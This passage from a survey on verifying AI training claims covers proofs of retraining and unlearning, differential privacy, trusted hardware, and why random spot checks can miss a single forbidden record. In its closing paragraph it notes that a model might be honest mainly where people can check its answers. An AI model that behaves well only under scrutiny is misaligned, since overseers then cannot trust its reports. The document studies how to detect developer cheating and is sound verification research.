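A proof of retraining shows that the developer ran the stated algorithm on the committed data, but the developer may have had some freedom in choosing both. A developer who chooses its own batches could steer retraining back towards the old model. *zkUnlearner* notes that two earlier systems do not prevent this, one by Eisenhofer and colleagues that uses zero-knowledge proofs and one by Weng and colleagues that uses trusted hardware. *zkUnlearner* draws the batches with randomness that the developer cannot control and anyone can check. The noise in DP-SGD needs the same protection, because its guarantee would not hold if the developer could pick favourable noise.

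*zkUnlearner* also treats near-duplicates of deleted records as a threat, and has the developer prove whether any remaining record has almost the same effect on the weights. It is debatable whether keeping such a record should count as a violation. If another customer supplied a similar record and has not asked for its deletion, a model honestly retrained without the deleted record will still learn from the similar one. Removing the similar record would better protect the first customer, but it would also discard data that the other customer wanted used.

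The training data leave a larger gap. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that Confidential-DPproof certifies training on whatever data the developer supplies. If a dataset contains 50 copies of one person's record, a correct proof of ε = 1 for each record guarantees that person only about ε = 50. The paper suggests having people sign their own records, so the developer can prove that each record came from a different person.

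The verifier must also know that users' answers come from the committed model. Proofs of individual answers can show this, and they have recently become much faster to generate. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. In 2026, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. But such proofs cannot show that the developer has destroyed every copy of the old model.

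Trusted hardware adds less overhead, but the verifier has to trust its manufacturer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a protected area of an ordinary processor to monitor DP-SGD while untrusted GPUs do the heavy computation, and this adds only modest overhead. In Xia and colleagues' method, the developer commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, and trusted hardware later recomputes a random sample of them. This added 11% to 36% to training time.

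Spot checks of this kind are good at catching widespread cheating but often miss the use of a single forbidden record. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps and a record that should have been removed appears in ten of them. If recomputing any of those ten steps would expose it, checking 300 random steps finds the violation 26% of the time. The verifier would have to check about 2,600 steps to find it 95% of the time.

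### Properties with and without a definition

All these guarantees start from a precise definition. Unlearning, differential privacy and fair representations have one because each compares two specific things, such as an unlearned model and a retrained one. Claims about the training procedure can be just as precise, for example that the developer trained on a particular dataset for a given number of steps with a given amount of noise.

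A precise definition may still miss what people care about. A developer could retrain a model without a set of papers on dangerous viruses and prove every step, but the model might infer much of their content from textbooks left in the data. The guarantee covers only the influence of particular documents, while people worry about what the model can help someone do.

Honesty is harder still to guarantee, because there is no agreed formula to prove. If honesty means asserting only what the model believes, verifying it would require a way to read the model's beliefs, and a probe trained to do that would have all the weaknesses of other probes. Honesty could instead mean a high score on questions with known answers. Liang and colleagues propose proofs of this type for other properties, such as a model's loss on examples of refusals or toxic text. A proof of the honesty score would rule out a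 falsely reported score, a substituted model, and weights chosen after the developer saw the questions, but the model could still tell the truth mainly where people can check the answer.
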